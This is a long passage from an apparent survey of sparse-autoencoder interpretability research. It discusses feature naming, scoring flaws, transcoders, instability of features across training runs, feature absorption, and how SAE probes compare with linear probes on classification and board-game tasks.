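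Few researchers train their own SAEs if a public set will do. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides SAEs for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, which have between 270 million and 27 billion parameters. The SAEs contain from about 16,000 to a million features. They use a third design, JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each feature and sets any activation below it to zero, so the number of active features can vary from token to token. Despite the release, the team has "deprioritized" fundamental research on SAEs, according to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*.

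Researchers usually measure an SAE's fidelity by the share of the activations' variance that it reconstructs, or by how much worse the model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the real activations. The two measures can give different results. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen3 models and found that doubling the number of active features from 80 to 160 made little difference to the variance explained but generally improved the model's predictions. The part of the activations that an SAE misses may therefore affect the model's predictions even when it is small.

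### Naming the features

Training produces directions identified only by number. People interpret a direction by looking at the inputs on which it is most active. Peng and colleagues show a feature that is active on passages about Constantinople, Byzantine art and the Eastern Roman Empire, in English, French and Spanish. "Byzantine Empire" is an obvious name for it. Nobody can interpret a million features by hand, so language models do most of the interpreting.

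In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) introduced a widely used procedure for describing features. They ran 10 million tokens of text through the model being studied and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they then gave a language model 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, with the active tokens highlighted, and asked it for a description. One feature was active in phrases such as "circle back" and "forced to retreat", and the language model described it as words for movement or change, often a return or reversal. Paulo and colleagues estimate the cost at $200 per million features.

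The choice of excerpts affects how a feature is described. When Paulo and colleagues used only the strongest examples, the descriptions were often precise but didn't fit the weaker ones. When they sampled evenly across all levels of activation, some descriptions became too broad to mean much.

A second language model then tests the description on new excerpts. In simulation scoring, it reads the description and predicts how active the feature is on each token. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the true activations. In detection, it decides which excerpts activate the feature. In fuzzing, it sees excerpts with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the description.

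These tests treat a feature as a detector of something in the text, but some features are easier to describe by their effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found one that made Google's Gemma 2 write words related to reputation, though no simple description of the input text predicted when it was active. They therefore added intervention scoring, which measures whether a feature's description fits what the model writes when someone activates the feature.

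Current versions differ in their details. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) limits descriptions to 20 words and has a model predict how active a feature is on each of 50 documents, on a scale from inactive to strongest. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has two language models from different companies write descriptions and test each other's.

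### What a naming score measures

A good score doesn't always mean a good description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, studied fuzzing tests on the public website Neuronpedia for 500 features of GPT-2 small, an early language model. Excerpts on which a feature was inactive had an average of 3.6 marked tokens, against 1.9 for the others. Chen wrote a rule that compares the number of marks on an excerpt with the number used for inactive excerpts in that test. The rule doesn't use the description or the text, but it was right 96.9% of the time, averaged over active and inactive excerpts. The language models that read the description were right 83.8% of the time.

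Chen found no sign that the language models had used the number of marks, and does not claim that published rankings of features are wrong. When Chen cut excerpts at random places to remove such clues, one scoring model's predictions correlated with the true activations at 0.331 with the right description and at 0.013 with another feature's. So the descriptions do contain information. But a score of 84% means little unless we know how a rule that ignores the description would score on the same test.

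The scores also depend on which excerpts are in the test. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the text collection, the random sample, the model writing the descriptions and the wording. On a small language model, the random sample alone accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores, and the design of the SAE for less than 7%. Average scores were fairly stable, but under three of the four scoring methods, the ten best-scoring features in one sample overlapped with the ten best in another no more than chance would predict. Someone who picks features for an explanation by their description scores may therefore be picking them largely at random.

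Another problem is that one accurate description can fit many features. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) reports that "plural nouns" describes 101 features in one set of annotations. The paper proposes testing each description against the features most similar to the one it describes. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* includes such a test, using excerpts on which the described feature is inactive but a similar one is active.

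### Text as the dictionary

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, remove the separate naming step by training two copies of a language model together. One turns a vector of activations into a few paragraphs of text, and the other learns to reconstruct the vector from the text alone. The text serves as z and can describe anything that can be put into words. The reconstructions explained 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations.

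Training rewards accurate reconstruction, which doesn't guarantee that the texts are true. They sometimes contain false details, such as a king the input never mentioned, although the general theme is usually right. The method also needs written examples to start from. When the researchers began with plain copies of the model, the first copy produced nonsense, so they began instead by training both copies on summaries written by Claude. The summaries showed the models what an explanation should look like, though nobody supplied a list of concepts.

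### Transcoders

An SAE describes the activations at one point in a network, but not how the network computes them. In a transformer, much of that computation happens in MLP sublayers, which process each token separately through a large number of neurons. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives an example of why this computation is hard to describe. Suppose an experiment on one input shows that a feature for Polish surnames before an MLP activates some other feature after it. One input isn't enough to tell whether English surnames would also activate that feature, or whether Polish surnames always do, because the MLP may behave differently on the next input.

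A transcoder has the same parts as an SAE, but its target is different. It receives the input of an MLP and learns to predict the output:

L = ‖MLP(h) − (W_dec z + b_dec)‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|, where z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc).

It therefore replaces the MLP with a wider one in which few units are active at once. The gain comes when transcoders replace the MLPs in several layers. The direct contribution of feature i in one layer to feature j in a later layer, before the later feature's ReLU, is

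zᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ),

where dᵢ is the direction that the earlier feature writes and eⱼ is the row of encoder weights that the later feature reads. Only zᵢ depends on the input. If dᵢ · eⱼ is 0.5 and the earlier feature has an activation of 3, it adds 1.5, and it would add 1.5 on any other input where its activation was 3. A researcher can find the largest contributions to a feature, then the largest contributions to those, and so trace a computation back towards the input. Similar arithmetic shows which tokens activate a feature directly. For one feature in GPT-2, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so Dunefsky and colleagues could recognise surnames without reading any examples.

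Such a general statement describes the transcoder, and it holds for the model only as far as the transcoder matches it. Barez and colleagues describe a test on an 18-layer model with cross-layer transcoders, whose features can contribute to the outputs of all later MLPs. When these transcoders replaced every MLP, the model's top prediction stayed the same on only about half of the prompts. Researchers can make the match exact for a single prompt by adding correction terms and holding the attention patterns fixed, but the traced computation then doesn't show why the attention heads attended to the tokens they did.

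Several comparisons favour transcoders for explaining MLPs. Dunefsky and colleagues looked at 50 features of each kind without knowing which was which, and found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder's and 38 of the SAE's, which is practically a tie. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, found larger differences with automatic scores. These are their results for a small model with 32 active features:

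| | SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing score | 74.6% | 85.4% | 86.4% |
| Detection score | 70.2% | 78.7% | 80.9% |
| Increase in the model's prediction loss | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |

The researchers scored all three methods with the same procedure, so its quirks matter less here than in comparisons between papers. The skip transcoder adds a linear map from the MLP's input straight to its output, so the features only have to account for what the map doesn't capture. The map is a large matrix that the researchers left for later work to interpret, so part of the improvement in fidelity comes from something the features do not explain.

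*Sparse Transformer* (2026) avoids naming scores by using a model whose MLP outputs are, by design, sums of a few vectors from a known list. Transcoders did better than SAEs on every measure in every configuration. An SAE could have represented the correct list exactly, so SAEs did not do worse because their dictionaries were too small.

### Choosing features for an explanation

An explanation of why a model refuses a request can't list 65,536 features. The least compute-intensive way to shorten the list is to subtract each feature's mean activation on requests the model answers from its mean on requests it refuses. Features with large differences correlate with refusal, but they may not cause it.

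Regression predicts the behaviour from all the features at once, usually with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. Peng and colleagues describe similar work to find features of news headlines that predict how many people click. Overlapping features and missing variables can make the results misleading, as they can with hand-built concepts.

Attribution uses the model's own computation. For an output y, such as the score for beginning a reply with "Sorry", it multiplies each feature's activation by the slope of y:

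attribution of feature i = zᵢ × ∂y/∂zᵢ.

This estimates how much y would fall if the feature were absent, and one backward pass through the network gives the estimate for every feature. The estimate assumes that the slope stays the same as the feature's value goes to zero.

In an intervention, researchers remove the feature, or add it where it was absent, and run the rest of the model to see what changes. Barez and colleagues recommend testing whether removing the feature removes the behaviour, whether activating it alone produces the behaviour, and whether the feature affects anything else. Each feature needs a separate run, so researchers often find candidates first with a method that needs less computation.

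The methods can disagree. Suppose y = min(1, z₁ + z₂), and both features have an activation of 1 on refused requests and 0 otherwise. Comparing averages picks out both features. Attribution gives both a score of 0 because y has reached its maximum and small changes to the features don't affect it. Removing either feature alone also changes nothing, but removing both reduces y from 1 to 0.

He and colleagues combined two of these steps in their study of refusal. They wrote one example, in which a user asks how to hack into a computer and the assistant declines, and selected the features that were active most often and most strongly during the reply. They found that activating these features could steer the models towards refusing. They counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry". This leaves some doubt about what the features represent, since a feature for apologising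 could also be active in the example and produce the phrase.

### Where people come back in

The refusal study shows that people still decide a lot after an algorithm has found the features. They wrote the example used to select features and the hand-built detector used to measure success, which was a list of phrases.

People also choose the training data. He and colleagues trained their SAEs on educational web pages, although the models they studied were chat assistants. McDougall and colleagues first trained their SAEs on text like that used to train Gemma, then continued training the ones for chat models on real users' prompts and the models' replies. The text used for naming matters too, because a feature that is never active in it can't be named. When Paulo, Mallen and colleagues ran an SAE with about 131,000 features on 10 million tokens of web text, 15% of the features were never active.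 On another collection, closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% were.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) adds that the designer chooses the number of features in a dictionary, while the number in the model is unknown.

Selecting among learned features can bring back an entire hand-built vocabulary. In *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, Du, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on their own version of Othello-GPT without board labels. From each training run, they then kept up to 50 features that best predicted whether a square was empty, the player's own or the opponent's, and mapped the squares these features matched. The maps showed clear patterns at the edges and in the centre of the board. This selection would have left out any feature that tracked something other than the contents of a square, however much the network used it.

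## What choices remain hidden in learned features?

Nobody chooses the features of a sparse autoencoder one by one, but they still depend on how the dictionary is trained. If they were the model's own variables, the list should not change much with the training setup. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) write that such a list would have to be unique and complete, and that its features could not be broken into smaller ones. They tested this by changing the size of the dictionary. Other researchers have changed the encoder, the random seed and the training data, and each change produced different features.

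### Dictionary size

Leask and colleagues took eight SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, meaning no feature with a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more. Adding one of these features, such as the one for the phrase "make sure", to the smallest dictionary usually improved its reconstructions because it added missing information. The other 879 resembled features already there, and adding them usually made the reconstructions worse because the same information was then counted twice, so they were useful only as replacements.

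The replacements were not always one for one. Sometimes a feature splits into more specific ones in a larger dictionary. In an earlier study that Leask and colleagues cite, a feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, split into three. Leask and colleagues also found features in the larger dictionaries that each resembled several features from a smaller one, as if those had merged.

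We should expect a sparsity penalty to merge features, because it favours one feature over two that rebuild the same activations. With three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary might have six features and use two per picture, such as "blue" and "square" for a blue square. A dictionary with room for nine features can give each combination its own feature and use only one per picture, although this adds no information.

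Leask and colleagues tested whether real features are combinations of this kind by training a second SAE on the 49,152 feature directions of one of their dictionaries. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 features and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It split the direction for Albert Einstein into features for scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model given only the descriptions of the parts picked the right original feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

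The parts explained 55% of the variance in the directions, so the larger dictionary's features were not just sums of the smaller set. The meta-SAE's parts are no more fundamental than the features they came from, because they also depend on a sparsity constraint and a size that somebody chose. The model may well use "Einstein" as a unit even though the direction can be decomposed. Still, the experiment shows that an SAE feature need not be a smallest unit. No dictionary size looked complete either, since the reconstruction error was still falling at 98,304 features.

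### Encoder design

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) shows that each common type of encoder can isolate only concepts with a certain geometry. A ReLU or JumpReLU feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from the others. A TopK feature is active wherever it ranks among the K strongest, which gives it a wedge-shaped region. TopK also uses the same number of features for every input, however complex the input is.

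Their first synthetic test used clusters of points in two dimensions, each standing for a concept. A straight line could separate the outlying clusters from the rest, but any line that took in a whole cluster closer to the origin also took in points from others. The researchers used F1 to score how well each feature picked out one cluster. ReLU and JumpReLU features scored a perfect 1 on an outlying cluster but never above 0.5 on an inner one, and 0.5 is what a feature would score on each of three equally large clusters if it were active on all three. TopK features had similar scores on both clusters, neither of them very high.

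The second test had five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, varying in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained at least 80% of a cluster's variance only when K was larger than the cluster's dimension. ReLU and JumpReLU reached that level for nearly all the clusters because they can use more features for clusters with more dimensions.

Hindupur and colleagues then designed an encoder, SpaDE, that measures the distance from the activations to a set of learned prototypes and can vary how many features it uses. It scored 1 on both clusters in the first test, which is unsurprising because they designed it for data of this kind. SpaDE also makes an assumption of its own, that distance separates concepts. Flat boundaries separate clusters much more easily in thousands of dimensions than in two, but some concepts in real models do have awkward shapes, such as the days of the week, which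 language models represent in a circle. On activations from DINOv2, an image model, SpaDE's best features matched the ten classes of object more closely than the other designs' best features did.

Researchers usually compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction against sparsity. In *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (2025), a shorter account of the same work, Hindupur and colleagues point out that these plots do not show which concepts an SAE can extract. Two SAEs with the same scores may have found different concepts.

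The angle between two learned features also depends partly on smaller details of the encoder. Take two features whose directions have a cosine similarity of 0.6, and an input that contains both at a strength of 1. If the encoder has to use the same unit-length directions as the decoder and has no bias, it computes 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 for each, and the reconstruction is 60% too large. Training can fix this only by making the two directions perpendicular. A bias of −0.6 would correct both values without changing the directions. Costa and Tolooshams (2026) work out the general case in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*. They confirmed on a small language model that constrained encoders reduce the overlap between features that are active together, while a bias or a separate encoder direction lets the overlap remain. Someone who reads the angle as a measure of how closely the model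 relates two concepts could therefore be misled.

### Random seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs that differed only in their random initial weights. Both had 32,768 features and were trained on activations from Pythia 160M, a small research model, for the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They then paired each feature of one SAE with a feature of the other to maximize the similarity of the pairs, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

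Only 42% of the features were shared between runs. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger model, the figure was 30%. Training more SAEs only slowly increased the proportion of features with a match. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one still had no match in the other eight. The shared proportion also fell as dictionaries grew.

Unmatched features were often easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 in a detection test. Its closest available partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 and was active on fragments of longer words. Someone with only the second SAE would have had no reason to suspect the first feature existed. Paulo and Belrose also learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in the original Gemma Scope collection started from the same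 seed, so features may match across those SAEs partly for that reason.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found more overlap between runs in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of the features were "stable", reappearing in at least 95%, and 10% were "unstable", reappearing in at most 5%. The higher overlap may be due to the different model and layer, the smaller dictionary and a looser definition of a match, which ignores the encoder.

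The unstable features also mattered less. Gerasimov and colleagues deleted random sets of features from the reconstructions, taking four unstable features for every stable one because unstable features are active less often. Deleting the unstable ones still damaged the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions much less. Many unstable features respond to fragments of spelling. The word "substring" appears in 39% of their automatic descriptions and in 11% of those for stable features. The damage measurements are averages over ordinary text, so a feature that hardly matters on average could still matter for a rare behaviour that someone wants to explain.

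A feature may fail to reappear because many sets of directions can describe the same plane. The researchers built an artificial dataset from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions and the other 20 all lay in one plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost every time, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The runs found the same plane but split it into different directions.

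Gerasimov and colleagues think something similar happens in GPT-2, where the unstable features from one run span much the same part of activation space as those from another. That part is large, with an effective dimension about 60% of the layer's, so some overlap would occur by chance. They don't claim that every unstable feature arises this way.

### Training data

Gerasimov and colleagues trained on between 10 million and 10 billion tokens and found that the share of unstable features fell with more training but levelled off at about 8%.

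Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples of activations with a reference trained on 500 million. They used the same strict test as Paulo and Belrose. These are the shares of features that matched the reference for Google's Gemma 2 2B, where BatchTopK is a version of TopK that fixes the average number of active features instead of the number for each token:

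| Activations used | ReLU | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28.4% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 41.1% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 47.3% | 28.9% |

The reconstructions were already close to the reference at 5 million and very close at 25 million. An SAE can therefore nearly reach its final reconstruction quality while most of its features still differ from those it would have after more training. In one matched pair of features with middling similarity, the small-sample SAE's feature was active on medical terms, while the reference SAE's feature was active on mathematical expressions and code.

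The true overlap may be even lower than the table shows. Two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues publish have the same index number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the runs had started from the same random weights. Runs with different seeds would presumably share fewer features.

The choice of activations to train on also matters. Ghosh and colleagues picked activations that were as far apart as possible instead of sampling at random. This gave higher scores for automatic descriptions in 79% of comparisons, but worse reconstructions. An SAE can thus learn more readable features from a less representative sample of the model's activations.

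### A general feature with holes in it

Some features look simple but have exceptions that nobody would guess from their names. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for words starting with L and another for the word "lion". Both should be active on "lion". But, as with the blue square, the sparsity penalty is lower if the "lion" feature also represents "starts with L" and the general feature stays inactive, and the reconstruction is just as good. The general feature then means "starts with L, unless the word is *lion*", and it may have many more exceptions.

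This is feature absorption, which *A is for Absorption* (2024) named and measured. First letters make a good test because the right answer is always known. A probe finds the direction in the activations that indicates a given letter, and the researchers then look for the SAE features that track the letter best. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) counts a case as full absorption if all of these features are inactive and a single other feature supplies at least 40% of the signal along the probe's direction.

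*A is for Absorption* found that features which seemed to track first letters varied widely in accuracy, and that none of the Gemma Scope SAEs matched a linear probe. In the paper's case study, the absorbing feature also affected the model's use of the first letter, which the feature's name doesn't suggest. Adjusting the SAE's size and sparsity helped only partly. More data isn't a dependable remedy either, since Ghosh and colleagues' small-sample SAEs often had less absorption than the reference.

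Absorption is hard to notice by reading examples. Every input that activates the general feature starts with L, so the description looks right. The errors are inputs that should activate the feature but don't, and a list of its strongest examples leaves those out. A surrogate built on this feature would need a separate term for "lion", and a reader might take that term to mean that the model treats lions specially.

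### Readable features from a network that has learned nothing

A feature with a clear description may not reflect anything the model learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) tested this with SAEs trained on transformers whose weights were still random. Automatic scores did not distinguish these SAEs from ones trained on real models. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the control with GPT-2 and also found that features from the random network could get high detection scores.

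A random network can produce readable features because its activations still depend on the text. The same word produces similar activations wherever it occurs, so an SAE can find a direction for it. A good description of a feature therefore shows that a pattern exists in the text and that the activations preserve it, but it does not show that training made the model represent the pattern or that the model uses it.

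Gerasimov and colleagues found that stability across seeds did distinguish the two networks. The share of stable features collapsed on the random network, while the trained one kept a large stable set across a wide range of matching thresholds. Reproducing a feature is therefore a better test than naming it, at least for ruling out this failure, but it doesn't show that the model uses the feature.

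### The coffee feature and the coffin

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) examined public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and their automatic feature descriptions on Neuronpedia. They had some success at first. A feature described as "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on English, German and Japanese text about coffee, and strengthening it changed the model's stated favourite drink from a margarita to coffee.

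Another feature, described as "references to coffee", was active on the token "coff", including in "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it and gave the model a sentence about lowering something at a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". A "Morocco" feature was active on "morsel" and "morals". A feature for "drinks, particularly wine and coffee" was active after "cup of", even in "cup of poison", but not on the word "coffee" by itself. A feature that supposedly represented climate change was active on 97% of all tokens.

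They also found five coffee features in a single layer, with descriptions such as "references to cafés and coffee culture". For each feature, they chose ten words or phrases that suited its description and measured how active all five features were on them. The intended feature was the most active in only two of the five cases, so the descriptions could not reliably be used to pick the right feature.

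Ronge and colleagues went looking for these examples, and they give no error rate. The "coff" feature is also consistent in its own way, because suppressing it removed only the words that activated it. "The letters *coff*" would have been a good name for it. The researchers reply that the method was supposed to find human concepts, not strings of characters. That is a fair objection to the larger claims people make for SAEs, but a feature for a word fragment may still correctly describe what the model has at that layer.

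Part of the trouble comes from naming features after their strongest examples. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues had already found that the resulting descriptions fit weaker activations badly. Relying on the strongest examples can also hide differences between networks. In *Representational Difference Explanations*, Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025) trained a small network to recognise handwritten 3s, 5s and 8s, and compared an early version that was 94% accurate with the final version at 98%. For each version, they extracted three concepts by non-negative matrix factorisation and displayed the images with the largest values. The two sets of images looked almost the same. The networks differed on ambiguous digits, which had smaller values and so never appeared in the display. SAEs and k-means clustering also failed to reveal the difference. The researchers found it by searching directly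 for groups of images that one network represented as similar and the other did not.

### What activates a feature and what it causes

Even an accurate description of what activates a feature may reveal little about the feature's effects. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent in *From Input to Output* that describes both a feature's inputs and its effect on the model's output, and tests each description. To test the input description, the agent writes texts that should activate the feature and similar texts that should not. To test the output description, it strengthens the feature and checks which tokens become more likely.

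They applied it to 250 Gemma Scope features from five layers of Gemma 2 2B, and both descriptions passed for 215. In 70.7% of these 215, the text that activated the feature differed in meaning from the words the feature promoted. Most of these differences (63.7% of the 215) were shifts between related ideas. For instance, a feature active on "tourism" made the model more likely to write "Malibu", "Kauai" and "Puglia". In another 7% of the 215, the researchers found no established connection, as with a feature active on "progress" that promoted British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry". In the remaining 29.3%, the meanings matched, as with a feature active on construction materials that promoted "mortar" and "limestone".

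Many of the shifts are expected in a model that predicts the next word, because a text about tourism often goes on to name a destination. The exact percentage also depends on where one draws the line between the same idea and a related one. Liu and colleagues drew it with a language model's help and their own review. But most published descriptions cover only a feature's inputs, so if someone explains the model's output by saying that a "tourism" feature was active, readers will probably guess wrong about what the feature did.

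### Can better designs settle the matter?

Some designs are far more stable than others. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several on the same layer of GPT-2, always with 16,384 features:

| Design | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
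| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several levels of sparsity. In this table, more stable dictionaries reconstruct activations less well, but Gerasimov and colleagues largely avoided this trade-off. They pooled the features from several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the features most likely to reappear and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable features, but the method requires training several SAEs to produce one. They also list other designs that improve consistency, including one that ties features to typical data points and one that puts features in a fixed order.

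Features can be stable across runs and still be wrong. Training favours merging "blue" with "square" and absorbing "starts with L" into "lion", so every run could learn exactly the same flawed features. The L1 penalty may be stable partly because it pushes every run towards the same compromises. Absorption needs its own remedies, such as Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries so that a small set of general features has to reconstruct the model's activations without the specific ones.

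The other reply is that nobody needs a single correct dictionary, because several can be useful at once. Two maps of a city can use grids at different angles without either being wrong. Paulo and Belrose regard an SAE's features as a practical way of dividing up activation space. Leask and colleagues likewise recommend trying several sizes and keeping whichever suits the task, while remaining unsure whether a canonical set exists at all. (Whether any system has one correct set of variables is a question for a later section.)

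This works well for someone who wants to steer a model or find a pattern in its data, and who can check whether the chosen features work for that purpose. But it means giving up on the more ambitious goal of listing every feature in a model, which Paulo and Belrose trace to earlier work at Anthropic. With such a list, researchers might be able to verify claims such as "this model will never lie". The list would have to be complete, though, and 35% of the features in one of Paulo and Belrose's SAEs were missing from all eight others.

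## Which works better when the concept is already known?

A dictionary that leaves out many of a model's features could still be useful if it did a particular job well. This is easiest to check when someone can already name the concept and label examples of it. They can then train a probe on the labels or look for SAE features that match the concept. The next section covers finding concepts that nobody has thought of.

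### Why a probe should win, and when it might not

An SAE computes its feature activations z from the model's activations h alone, so z can't contain more ordinary information than h about a concept C:

I(z; C) ≤ I(h; C).

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) computes its features z from the model's activations h, so the best possible classifier that uses z can't beat the best possible classifier that uses h. Real SAEs also lose some of the information in h, as their imperfect reconstructions show.

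But nobody finds the best possible classifier from a handful of labelled examples, and a better-organised form may help with that. Suppose that h has 1,000 dimensions, each with independent noise of variance 1. The concept shifts the average by 2 along one direction when it is present and by 2 the opposite way when it is absent. Someone who knew the direction would classify 98% of inputs correctly. Someone who estimates it from n examples of each class, by subtracting one average from the other, also picks up noise from all 1,000 dimensions, and the accuracy is about

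Φ(4 / √(4 + 1000/(2n))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That comes to 71% with 10 examples of each class and 97% with 1,000. Now suppose that an SAE has a feature for the concept, but a lossy one that shifts by only 1.5. It gives 93% accuracy however few labels there are, as long as someone picks the right feature. The feature wins easily with 10 examples of each class and loses with 1,000.

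### 113 classification tasks

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, looked for this advantage on 113 yes/no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, whether an athlete plays basketball and whether one sentence implies another. For each text, they recorded the activations of Google's Gemma 2 9B at the last token. They trained five kinds of baseline classifier on these activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. For the SAE probes, they fitted a logistic regression to the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average activation differed most between the two classes.

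With so many classifiers to choose from, some SAE probe will beat the baselines on a given test set by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore simulated a practitioner who trains every available method, keeps the one with the highest validation AUC, and then measures its AUC on separate test data. They did this once with SAE probes among the options and once without. The difference in test AUC is what the SAE probes add, and it can be negative, because a probe with a lucky validation score may displace a better method.

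With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the practitioner picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and having the option slightly lowered the average test AUC. That is no surprise with so much data. The harder conditions were the real test:

| Condition | What the researchers varied | Average effect of using SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful improvement at any size |
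| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | No meaningful improvement at any ratio |
| Label noise | Up to half of the labels flipped | No meaningful improvement at any level |
| Changed inputs | Altered test texts for 8 tasks | Often worse than logistic regression |

In the last two conditions, the validation data no longer resemble the test data, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

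The toy example suggests two reasons why scarce data did not favour the SAE. The SAE's features may not match the tasks' concepts closely enough, or ordinary probes may need fewer examples than the toy example implies, because real activations don't have equal noise in every direction.

In one of the changed-input tasks, which was to detect the phrase "living room", a learned feature matched the concept poorly. The feature was described as "mentions of living rooms", and its AUC fell from 0.99 on English text to 0.64 on French translations. The researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the feature was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one. They had first suspected that the SAE probe was relying on irrelevant features, such as one for scientific equipment. But when they kept only the most relevant of the probe's eight features, as ranked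 by a language model, the AUC rose by just 0.024.

One SAE feature seemed to have an advantage over logistic regression on CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. In a sample of these sentences, a majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels, and on that 25% the feature agreed with the vote much more often than logistic regression did. However, the two were about equally accurate on the whole sample, so the feature must have done worse where the labels were right. Even random guessing would beat a classifier that reproduces the labels on the mislabelled sentences, because it would get half of them right instead of none, so a good score on those sentences may not show much grasp of grammar.

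### The effect of a weak baseline

An earlier Anthropic study found SAE probes slightly better than ordinary probes on a single dataset. It took each feature's maximum over all tokens, and did the same with each raw activation for the baseline. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this works badly for raw activations. In their tests, SAE probes won on 2.2% of tasks when all probes used only the last token. That share rose to 19.6% when only the SAE probes could use all the tokens, then fell to 8.7% with the addition of a baseline that learns how much weight to give each token.

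In their review of 138 studies, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) also found that the baseline matters. They caution that token pooling can't fully explain why studies disagree about classification, because one study with positive results also examined pooling. For a known target, they advise starting with a well-tuned supervised probe.

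Better SAEs might still change the result. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found that newer ones did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. Researchers now use the 113 tasks as a benchmark. *Beyond SAEs* (2026), for example, scores a dictionary by how well its one or five best features do on each task. Such scores rank dictionaries but don't show whether any of them beats a probe that can use every activation. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a linear probe predicted errors in a particle's estimated direction with an AUC of 0.925, while no single SAE feature passed the researchers' tests for that concept.

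### Board games with a known answer

In a board game the correct position is always known, whereas nobody has a list of the concepts that a language model uses. For *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained more than 500 SAEs on Othello-GPT and as many on a similar network trained on 16 million human chess games. They used activations from just before White's moves, so that "mine" always meant "white".

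They scored the SAEs on coverage and reconstruction. For coverage, they took each possible fact about a square, such as "there is a white knight on f3", found the single feature that detected it best, and averaged those features' F1 scores. For reconstruction, they found all the features for each fact that were active almost only when it was true, meaning at least 95% of the time. They took the fact to be true whenever any of those features was active, then compared the resulting board with the real one.

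| | SAE, network with random weights | SAE, trained network | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess: coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess: reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello: coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
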